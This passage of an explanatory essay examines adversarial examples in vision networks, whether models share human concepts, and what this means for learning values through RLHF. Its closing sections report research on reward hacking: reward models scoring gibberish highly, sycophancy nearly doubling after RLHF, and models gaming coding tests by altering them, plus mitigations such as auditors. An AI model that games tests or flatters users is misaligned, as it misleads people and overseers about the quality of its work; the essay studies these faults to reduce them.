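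The improvement may occur because the faint patterns deleted early in training include many of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. By the time these patterns appear, the network can already classify most pictures using stronger ones, so it gains less from learning them. When parts of the training were tested separately, contrast contributed most to both robustness and shape bias, which fits this explanation. A useful next step would be to compute perturbations on these networks and show them to people, as Gaziv and colleagues did with adversarially trained networks.

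### Fine-tuning on similarity judgments

Networks often judge similarity differently from people, especially when comparing very different kinds of things. One vision transformer placed lizards closer to plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds than to other animals. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this using people's choices in the odd-one-out task.

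They had too few human judgments to train large models directly, so they used a teacher model:

1. They adjusted the internal responses of a large vision model so that its choices, and its uncertainty about them, resembled people's. On new judgments it reached 61.7% accuracy, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7%.
2. They used the adjusted model to group ImageNet pictures into broad categories, and made sets of three with two pictures from one group and one from another.
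3. The teacher rated how similar the pictures in each set were, and other models learned to reproduce its ratings.

To test the results, they collected new judgments from 473 people. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority choice on 36% to 57% of sets, where chance was 33%. The fine-tuned models agreed on 66% to 69%. A single person agreed with the majority of the others on 62%, but a model can exceed that by learning the most common choice, which doesn't make it more human-like than a person. After fine-tuning, the models' uncertainty also better predicted how long people took to answer, with the correlation on these sets rising from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

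Fine-tuning also helped models learn new categories from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. It improved accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this an improvement in robustness, but these are natural photographs without calculated perturbations, so the result doesn't show that adversarial robustness improved.

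There is some reason to expect little improvement in resistance to attack. The training rewards a model for putting lizards near other animals, but doesn't penalise it if a tiny change to the picture moves the lizard away from them. It also discourages large changes to the original weights, so the model may keep most of its sensitivity to faint patterns. If so, better similarity judgments and resistance to attack would each require their own training.

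### Models that combine vision and language

The wording of the task can change which cue determines the answer of a model that takes both pictures and text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a caption for each category. Jaini and colleagues found that its shape bias was 80% with one caption per category, but 57% with a combination of 80 differently worded captions. Its average accuracy was 55% with the single caption and 71% with the combination, so the wording that produced the more human-like shape bias was worse for recognising objects.

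Chatbots that can discuss pictures usually have a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model that uses those numbers to write an answer. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that on cue-conflict images, such models make errors similar to one another's and to those of their vision encoders. This suggests that wording has a limited effect, because a prompt can direct the language model to shape or texture but can't restore information that the encoder has discarded. People can also name many of the textures when asked, so a shift caused by wording isn't in itself a sign of alien vision.

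More recent tests require more than naming an object. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

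Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four unrelated questions all right only 89% of the time. The kinds of mistakes models made are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. However, the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so its scores don't show how often models misread everyday pictures.

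Models do much worse when a task requires careful inspection of many parts of a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting faces or separate regions. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, answered 9 of 85 questions correctly, while three people averaged 96%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 questions that people can easily answer. These failures show that models don't reliably get the same information from a picture as people do, but a model can miscount objects and still recognise each one.

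None of these exams includes a search for small changes that would fool a particular model, so higher scores wouldn't show that models resist attacks like those in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*.

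## What do a model's errors show about the concepts it has?

A model's errors on perturbed pictures show that it relies on patterns people mostly ignore, but they don't show that it lacks the concepts people have. It could have a concept close to the human one and still let other patterns override it. The argument for alien concepts leaves this possibility out. It goes as follows:

1. Two systems share a concept only if they classify the same cases in the same way.
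2. People and networks classify perturbed pictures differently.
3. Therefore, people and networks do not share the concepts they use to classify those pictures.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is so strict that two people could fail to meet it, and premise 2 compares networks under worst-case attack with people who have never faced an equivalent attack.

### What a system knows and what it does

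*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) challenges premise 1 with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float without support. They drop toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

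The distinction can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers tried teaching one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words but no grammar, which suggests that the vocal tract was not the main obstacle.

Firestone recommends removing such obstacles before comparing people with machines. Elsayed and colleagues did this by putting a simulated retina in front of their networks, and Zhou and Firestone did it by making people choose from a network's labels. Sometimes people and machines need different versions of the task. In one earlier experiment, people's accuracy at recognising objects in small patches of a picture fell sharply once the patches shrank below a critical size. Network accuracy fell gradually, but the researchers had picked the patches using human responses. With patches picked using a network's responses, network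 accuracy fell sharply too, so the original result was weak evidence of a basic difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

This defence works better for some errors than for others. A network that labels a pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle" may have no better label on its list. But when it labels a perturbed image of a bear "truck", "bear" is on the list and the network receives every pixel with no time limit, so none of the usual obstacles explains the error. These obstacles better explain why humans respond differently. Firestone notes that some perturbations are too small to change what an ordinary screen displays, so viewers never receive them.

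Even a difference that survives a fair test may not be permanent. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks scored at or near chance on such problems. People learn one of the problems from six examples, but the best network couldn't learn it from a million. Some researchers concluded that networks without feedback connections can't learn such relations efficiently. Funke, Borowski and colleagues later argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that this kind of visual reasoning might not need feedback. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction between competence and performance to language models.

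### People with the same concept also disagree

In 2015, some people saw the dress in a widely shared photograph as black and blue, while others saw it as white and gold. Firestone also imagines two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one of whom says "man" and the other "marble". Nobody would conclude that they see the world in fundamentally different ways. If sharing a concept required giving the same answer in every case, hardly any two people would share one. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability.

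A more reasonable version of premise 1 would require a network to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Sharing a concept would then be a matter of degree. Robust networks still fall short of that standard on the images made by Reznik and colleagues.

But the looser premise allows for disagreement only about cases that divide people, such as the dress. People easily agree that a photograph of a bear with faint static shows a bear, so a network that classifies it as a truck still departs from the human concept.

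### Could each person have adversarial examples too?

Premise 2 is true of the perturbations that researchers can make. But Kriegeskorte (2015), in a review of neural networks as models of the brain, pointed out that computing an adversarial perturbation requires full knowledge of the network's connections, which no technique can provide for a brain. People might therefore have adversarial examples that nobody can find. These could depend on the quirks of one brain, so that an image designed to fool one person would not fool another.

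If such images exist, the argument for alien concepts also rules out concepts that people share. Two people would classify some perturbed pictures of bears differently, so by premise 1 they would not share the concept of a bear.

Kriegeskorte suspects on theoretical grounds that adversarial images for humans exist. Any system that learns from a limited number of examples has to make assumptions about all the other possible inputs, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. Exploiting those errors in a person would be hard even with a full map of the brain, because the image would have to stay in exactly the right place on the retina. Guo and colleagues ran the closest experiments so far, on a monkey's visual cortex, but they measured only the neurons' responses and not what the monkey saw.

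Many adversarial examples transfer between networks with similar training, so those networks share mistakes that people mostly don't make. Weaknesses unique to each person would not explain this difference. Kriegeskorte notes that adversarial examples would be easy to dismiss if each fooled only the network it was made for. The case for alien concepts depends on what patterns lie behind the shared mistakes.

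### Patterns that work like lens flare

Many of these patterns are the non-robust features that help networks classify ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that a pattern can be useful for prediction without being a real feature of the object. Researchers had mostly asked whether networks were responding to signal or noise. Buckner adds a third possibility, the artifact, which is an informative pattern that the recording or processing method helped create.

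Lens flare is the simplest example. A viewer can use the flare in a photograph to work out the light source's position and brightness. But the flare was not in the scene, and its appearance depends on the lens as well as the light. It doesn't fool people, because they know how cameras produce it.

A mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. One can approximate a signal that jumps between −1 and 1 by adding up smooth waves:

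(4/π) · (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

The sum overshoots next to the jump no matter how many waves one adds. Adding more moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but its peak settles at about 1.18 instead of 1. The overshoot is therefore very useful for locating the jump but misleading about the signal's height.

If non-robust features are artifacts, a network that relies on them resembles a viewer who mistakes lens flare for a flying saucer. The viewer may have ordinary concepts of lamps and aircraft but not know enough about cameras. Buckner also takes seriously the possibility that non-robust features are real patterns that people can't see, like some contrasts in birds' plumage. Many birds have an extra type of colour sensor and can see these contrasts where people see only uniform darkness. A person who dismissed the contrasts as artifacts would misunderstand the birds' mating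 displays.

Buckner suggests several ways to tell the difference. One is to find out which design choices produce a pattern, as researchers did when they traced the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images to one step in generating them. Another is to look for the same pattern with very different methods, since an artifact of one method should not appear with the others.

Existing results on that second test are mixed. Networks with different architectures can learn from the same non-robust features, but Li and colleagues found that those features were much less useful for training without labels. Some of the features may therefore be artifacts of learning from labels.

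Buckner's remaining test is whether changing the pattern changes the thing itself. On bicycle rides through a forest in Germany, flickering sunlight regularly gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura reliably indicated that forest, but stopping the aura with medicine would not have changed the trees. The test is hard to apply to photographs, because changing a photograph of a bear doesn't affect the bear. It works better in a field like chemistry. If chemists could produce a chosen shape by altering a pattern that a network had detected in a protein, the pattern would be more than an artifact.

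### Which rule did the network learn?

Buckner connects these questions to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose "grue" means green before a certain future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two rules predict different colours after that date. The puzzle is why the evidence should support only the first rule.

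The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because it starts from "green" and "blue," so the date doesn't show that the word is artificial. If "bleen" means blue before the date and green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their practices. The philosopher W. V. Quine added that evolution shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. That is a reason to trust human categories, but it doesn't show that other categories wouldn't work.

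Wang (2026) gives an everyday example in *Visual Categorization*. A learner sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in another. The rule could be "bird or fish", "flies or swims", or "pink or grey". A penguin separates the first two rules, because it goes with the flamingo if the learner inferred "bird or fish" and with the tuna if the learner inferred "flies or swims".

In ordinary photographs, a bear's shape and the fine patterns that accompany it nearly always occur together, so a network can rely heavily on either. A perturbation separates them, as the penguin separates features that usually occur together, and the network's answer shows which it relied on more. Unlike "grue", the network's rule has no date after which it fails in nature; it keeps working on new photographs and fails when someone deliberately alters them.

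A photograph of a bear altered by two brightness steps is still a photograph of a bear. The network's trainers wanted it to label photographs by what they show, so by that standard "truck" is wrong, whatever rule produced it. But the network's "truck" output might mean "a truck, or anything with this fine pattern", in which case the answer is correct. Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that it has practical consequences for claims about what networks represent. Buckner makes the related point that there is usually no fact about what an artificially generated image really shows. This seems right for images that start as static, but not for slightly altered photographs.

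### Do capable models converge on the same concepts?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. The more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. If human categories were only one workable choice among many, we might expect separately trained systems to end up with different ones rather than converge.

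They also work out what models might converge on. In an idealised world, some models that learn which things occur together will represent two things, a and b, with a similarity of:

log [P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) · P(b))] + a constant

If two colours each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as chance would predict, so the first term is log 5. If pictures and sentences both record the scenes completely, a model trained on either should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found some support for this in real data, where similarities between colours calculated from photographs and from text both resembled how people perceive them.

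A wider test of the hypothesis used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then counted how many of their captions were also among the ten that a language model represented most similarly to the original picture's caption. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that the two models shared fewer than two of the ten on average. That is about 16 times what chance would produce among 1,024 pictures. Some of the disagreement may come from what captions leave out, since more detailed captions raised the score.

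The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system have no effect on anything far away. Predicting how a tyre will support a car requires knowing the pressure of the air inside it, but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth proposes that many kinds of learner will find the same useful summaries, and that everyday human concepts are mostly such summaries. If so, a capable model would probably have a concept of a bear much like ours. But the hypothesis doesn't require the model to use only that concept when it classifies a photograph, so adversarial errors wouldn't refute it.

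### Recent challenges to convergence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

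To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation with language-model ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on shared neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

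That conclusion is already disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting for taking the highest score can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so wider convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare and in whether they cover close neighbours or the whole set. The agreement on neighbours has survived these criticisms so far and is evidence of partly shared similarity judgments. However, it comes from unaltered pictures and is agreement among models, not between models and people.

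*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes four gaps between networks and brains. The first is the predictive gap. Networks' fit to high-level visual cortex has stopped improving, even though more training data still brings their behaviour closer to people's. Linsley and colleagues also found this gap.

Researchers usually predict neurons' responses from a network's units. Muzellec and Kar (2026) also tried to predict the units from the neurons, which was harder. Networks therefore seem to represent things that the recorded neurons don't. Predicting units from neurons worked better for adversarially trained networks, so some of what the neurons don't represent may be the fragile patterns that adversarial training suppresses.

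Other work had found that brains and very different networks share a small set of dimensions. Mineault reconciles the two findings by noting that the methods for finding shared dimensions give most weight to dimensions along which responses vary a lot. A network can also have many dimensions of its own, with only slight variation along each, and these methods will barely detect them.

A network can agree with people about ordinary photographs and still make bizarre errors. The best explanation is probably that it uses some dimensions that people don't. An attacker can alter an image along those dimensions even if they barely matter in natural pictures. If so, the errors show that the network has something extra, but not how much of the human concept it also has.

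### What monkeys can sort without language

All of this evidence concerns concepts that can be learned largely by looking. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, show that the results differ for other concepts. They trained three macaques to drag a picture into one of two boxes on a touchscreen. Juice for correct choices was the monkeys' only clue to the rule. When the rule was "animate or inanimate", they reached about 90% accuracy within a week.

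The monkeys did more than memorise the pictures. In a later version, they trained on 100 pictures and then saw thousands of new ones, and they did about as well on kinds of object that had not appeared in training as on those that had. They also coped with cartoons and silhouettes, so they didn't depend on realistic texture or on seeing a face. When the researchers assigned pictures to boxes at random, the monkeys learned much more slowly. They also learned to separate mammals from reptiles and amphibians, and big objects from small ones, even though an object's real size was unrelated to its size on the screen.

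The monkeys did badly on unusual examples, such as a coiled snake and a roast chicken (which counted as inanimate). Someone whose rule was "looks like an animal" might well get both wrong. Pictures that were hard for the monkeys also tended to be harder for people, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.43, although people rarely made errors.

The monkeys did poorly on two rules. With objects related to fire or water, such as lighters and bathtubs, they chose correctly on only 46% to 64% of new pictures. With objects from Western or Eastern culture, such as Easter eggs and mooncakes, they performed at chance. Networks trained only on images also did poorly, scoring 53% to 75% on fire and water and 46% to 60% on culture. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, did better than chance on both, and people were almost perfect. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' pattern of successes and failures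 was most like that of the image-only networks, while people's was most like that of networks trained with language.

Language may not be the only reason for CLIP's success. CLIP also trained on hundreds of times as many pictures as the standard ImageNet networks, and these probably included far more festivals and foods. The monkeys' failure doesn't prove that they could never learn the rule. They had only a few days of training and no experience of the customs involved, and a person who had never heard of a mooncake might not do much better.

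Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the monkeys have the concept "animate", only that they can sort pictures as if they did. Even so, the results separate two kinds of concept. Much of what distinguishes animals from objects is visible, so monkeys, people and networks can all learn it from pictures. But a mooncake is Eastern because of how people have used it, which its shape doesn't reveal. The monkeys' failure on this concept differs from an adversarial error because no misleading pattern caused it, so a network could resist every perturbation and still fail in the same way.

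## What follows for teaching values through human judgments?

A model can learn to predict people's moral judgments well without sharing the concepts behind them, and the difference may never show in ordinary cases. It is more likely to show when developers use those predictions to train a second model. That training favours the answers that the first model scores highest, which can include answers that people would reject. Many chatbots learn from human judgments in this way.

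### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to these choices.
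3. The language model writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the second step minimises the average of:

−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives an 88% probability to the choice the person made. The loss depends only on differences between answers that someone compared, so it doesn't directly constrain the scores of any others. The third step maximises the average of:

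r(x, y) − β · [how far the language model has drifted from its starting point]

The penalty, weighted by β, keeps the answers similar to those that people compared.

Suppose people judge how harmful an answer is by the injury it leads to, *d*, while the reward model detects only the distress it causes, *u*. Suppose also that the two were equal in every answer people compared: 1 for a rude remark, 4 for a threat and 8 for cruel advice that someone follows. Scoring answers by −*d* or by −*u* then ranks them identically in every training comparison, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two scores.

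Suppose someone with chest pain asks the chatbot whether to worry. An honest answer sends them to hospital, which frightens them but doesn't injure them (*d* = 0, *u* = 3). A soothing answer persuades them to stay at home (*d* = 8, *u* = 0). By people's concept of harm, the honest answer scores 0 and the soothing one −8. The reward model scores the honest answer −3 and the soothing one 0, so training makes the soothing answer more likely.

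The reward model doesn't need exactly the human concept to get this case right. If it gave injury a weight of *w* and distress a weight of 1 − *w*, it would rank the honest answer higher whenever *w* was above 3/11, or about 27%. But with *w* at 30%, it would still rank an answer that caused a little injury and no distress (*d* = 1, *u* = 0) above the honest one. A partly shared concept can therefore rule out the worst answers while still rewarding other harmful ones, which optimisation may find.

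*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the same point in general terms. A reward model can fit the observed preferences well and still be a poor target for optimisation.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a learner has to know which concepts a person is using before it can work out what the person values. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches someone act and infers the rewards they are pursuing. The standard version calculates:

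P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) · P(R)

Here R is a possible set of rewards, and T describes what each action really leads to. The learner assumes that the person knows T and plans well.

In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and the learner concludes that she prefers it.

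Rane and colleagues propose inferring the rewards together with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of the situation:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Suppose the learner sees Alice make three trips, and she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places. On the first trip she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. On the other two the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. The standard learner compares 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 for the bakery with 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 for the restaurant, and assigns a 95% probability to her preferring the restaurant. A learner that gives even odds to whether she knows about the unlocked buildings assigns a 91% probability to her preferring the bakery. Without the first trip, this second learner would assign about 65% to the restaurant. Joint inference therefore needs at least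 one observation, like the first trip, where Alice's choice reflects her preference whether or not she knows about the buildings.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do by ignoring the person's picture:

difference in performance ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · [the largest mismatch between T and T̃]

R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The mismatch is 2 if the person expects a completely different result from some action, as Alice does when she thinks an open door is locked. With γ = 0.9, the limit is then 180 times R_max. But at that γ, the total rewards from any two ways of acting can differ by at most 20 times R_max, so the limit doesn't rule out a serious error, though it isn't evidence that one occurs.

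Their simulations show that it can. In grid mazes with easily missed gaps in the walls, a simulated walker preferred one goal but hadn't noticed the gaps leading to it. The standard learner was confidently wrong about the walker's preference, while the joint learner got it right.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In that hard case, 70% inferred the walker's preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint learner's (0.970) than with the standard learner's (0.757), but each correlation is based on only four cases. The researchers had also told people in the instructions that walkers might overlook the gaps, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have thought of this themselves.

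In the example, Alice has missed a fact more than she lacks a concept. The learner had the correct map and chose between just two ways a walker might see it, both of which the researchers had written in by hand. Adversarial perturbations are a harder problem because the learner's own representation contains patterns that people ignore, and nobody has a list of the alternatives.

### The same word for different things

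*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to language. It begins with Quine's story of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. From what the linguist sees, the word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "a stage in a rabbit's life". Similarly, we can't tell from a chatbot's fluent use of a word what the word stands for in the model. One image classifier, for example, had learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background.

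Such differences can lead to different value judgments even when the values are the same. Young children think that pouring juice into a taller, thinner glass makes more of it. A child and an adult who both want to share juice equally may therefore disagree about which division is fair.

Rane and colleagues note that RLHF shapes a model's behaviour, but nobody knows whether it also leads the model to form human-like concepts. They consider language vital but not sufficient, and they recommend connecting words to pictures, sounds and physical experience, and letting people and models correct misunderstandings in conversation.

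If Quine's argument counts against AI, it also counts against people, since no amount of pointing would settle what another person means. Rane and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only as much shared understanding as people can expect of one another. They also think a model should have to provide more proof than a person, because people can assume that other people have similar bodies and experiences.

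### Do human-like representations make values easier to learn?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, start with a theoretical argument about teaching. A teacher describes a new object by comparisons, such as "it is more like a than b". If the student would judge a fraction ε of such comparisons the other way, the number of comparisons the student needs is proportional to:

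1 / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)]

A student who disagrees on 10% of comparisons needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons as one who always agrees, and a student who disagrees on 30% needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50% disagreement, the comparisons carry no information. Above 50% they become useful again, because a student who knows that it usually disagrees can reverse each one. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning, with the worst learning at medium alignment.

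To test this, they compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The most aligned models were the best at learning new categories from a few examples, and the least aligned did better than those in the middle. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example. The theory places the bottom of this U-shaped curve at 50% disagreement, but the statistical test placed it at the average alignment of the 491 models, so the result supports this explanation only if the two points are close.

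The five most aligned models by one measure averaged 60% accuracy on the difficult but unperturbed photographs of ImageNet-A, compared with 10% for five moderately aligned ones and 31% for the five least aligned. But the link between alignment and learning from a few examples was weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits. Alignment on photographs of everyday objects may therefore be a poor predictor of learning in a field as different as ethics.

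Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested moral judgments directly. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and compassion, with 20 people per scale.

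The researchers took similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning program. The program predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, so a low rating for one theft would lower its predictions for other thefts if they had high similarity scores. It made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received a noisy version of the human rating after each one. It then chose among the other 25 without any feedback.

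Programs with more human-like similarity scores generally chose better. For morality, the correlation between alignment and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new actions. The latter rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured alignment using only the similarities between old and new actions, which the program needs to generalise. For judgments of an action's difficulty, however, alignment brought no significant benefit on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because difficulty depends too much on the individual.

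Those correlations are less certain than the reported significance levels imply. Even a correlation of 0.13 was reported as highly significant, which would be impossible with 20 independent models. The calculation seems to have counted the 100 runs with each model as independent data points.

A control experiment makes the main result more convincing. When the program used people's similarity judgments, its choices among new actions had an average moral rating of 71, and 18 in 1,000 were rated below 50. When it used similarity based on the length of the descriptions, the average was 52, and 438 in 1,000 were rated below 50. When the program was rewarded for description length instead, the length-based version did better during learning. Human-like similarity is therefore useful for learning human values in particular, not for every task.

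Wynn and colleagues also let nine chatbots choose actions directly, and most averaged fewer than one bad choice per run. GPT-4 was one of the nine, yet its similarity scores correlated at only 0.40 with people's, the highest of the 20 models. A model can apparently make the moral choices people approve of while judging similarity rather differently. The wording may explain part of the mismatch, because the researchers asked people how "similar" two actions were and GPT-4 how "related" they were. The chatbots may also have seen these situations before, since the researchers adapted them from a public dataset.

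### High-scoring answers that people reject

These experiments test how well a model learns from judgments, but not what happens when something optimises against the trained model. The nearest comparison for text is with images that look like static to people but that a network labels with high confidence.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested three leading reward models by searching for such answers. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. When four people compared these answers with ordinary ones, they disagreed with the reward model's ranking in 79% to 100% of cases. The disagreement rate was 18% to 24% for answers from a chatbot that had simply trained too long against the same reward model.

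The faults mostly differed from one reward model to another, and answers that fooled one often didn't fool the others. The faults therefore resemble Nakkiran's adversarial bugs more than patterns that many networks share.

To fix these faults, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training comparisons, each paired with a better answer, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, their search for bad answers no longer succeeded. Chatbots could then train about three times as long before their answers got worse. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, and adding more bad answers made the results worse, perhaps because they were too alike. The method also misses any fault that the reward models share, because it finds bad answers by looking for disagreement between them.

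*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies such shared faults. It measures sycophancy by how often a chatbot gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. It also covers gaming, where a model passes a coding test without solving the problem, for example by altering the test. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

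| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| RLHF without a drift penalty | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| RLHF with a drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained by the method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model with an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

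RLHF made the model much more helpful but nearly doubled its sycophancy. The drift penalty reduced both. The auditor in the last row is a classifier that uses the reward model's internal responses to estimate the probability that an answer is actually good. Multiplying the reward by that probability (raised to a chosen power) lowers the reward for suspicious answers. This removed most of the added sycophancy with little loss of helpfulness, although gaming was still almost five times as common as before RLHF. The auditor stays fixed while the chatbot trains, so with longer or stronger optimisation the chatbot might learn to exploit the auditor's mistakes too.

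Sycophancy resembles the useful non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs more than gibberish does. People probably do tend to choose answers that agree with the user, so a reward model that detects agreement has learned a real pattern in the comparisons. That pattern becomes unreliable once a chatbot learns to produce agreement for its own sake.

Ono and colleagues borrowed a remedy from research on robust image classifiers. During training, a chatbot writes several answers to a prompt. Those with above-average scores become more likely, and the rest become less likely. For each answer, the researchers calculate how much the reward model's final weights would have to change to reverse that decision:

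Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A is the answer's score minus the group's average, h lists the answer's features inside the reward model, and h̄ is the average of those lists. The method multiplies the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a chosen margin of error. Suppose two answers both score 1 point above average, but the first answer's features differ from the average by 5 and the second's by 20. Their values of Δ are 1/5 = 0.2 and 1/20 = 0.05. With ε = 0.04, the first keeps 80% of its influence and the second keeps 20%.

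In most of their tests on summarising and following instructions, the method gave better answers than the alternatives, as scored by a separate reward model in place of people. The method allows for errors in how a reward model weighs its features, but not for missing features. If the reward model in the chest-pain example has no feature for injury, no change to its final weights will make it score the honest answer higher.

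Larger reward models don't solve the problem either. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger reward models delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. Its own experiments used reward models that score each step of reasoning. Models trained against them earned nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their final answers stopped improving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need to both limit optimisation and improve the reward, because weaker optimisation doesn't fix a bad reward and even a better reward can fail under strong optimisation.

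### Are adversarial examples a warning about values?

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment, and note that a decade of work has not solved it. They argue that alignment may be even harder than classifying pictures correctly, because an aligned system would have to behave well across an enormous range of possible images and texts. They measured only vision models, so they suggest but do not show that language models have a similar problem, with vast numbers of meaningless word sequences that make a given next word likely.

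Learning about values from language seems to give models good judgment about ordinary cases without making that judgment reliable under optimisation. Language contains far more information about harm or fairness than labelled photographs do. The chatbots made near-perfect choices in the study by Wynn and colleagues, and caption-trained networks are better than image-only ones at sorting objects by culture. But CLIP also learned from captions and still accepts static as a bedroom, and the reward models that gave high scores to gibberish were built from large language models.

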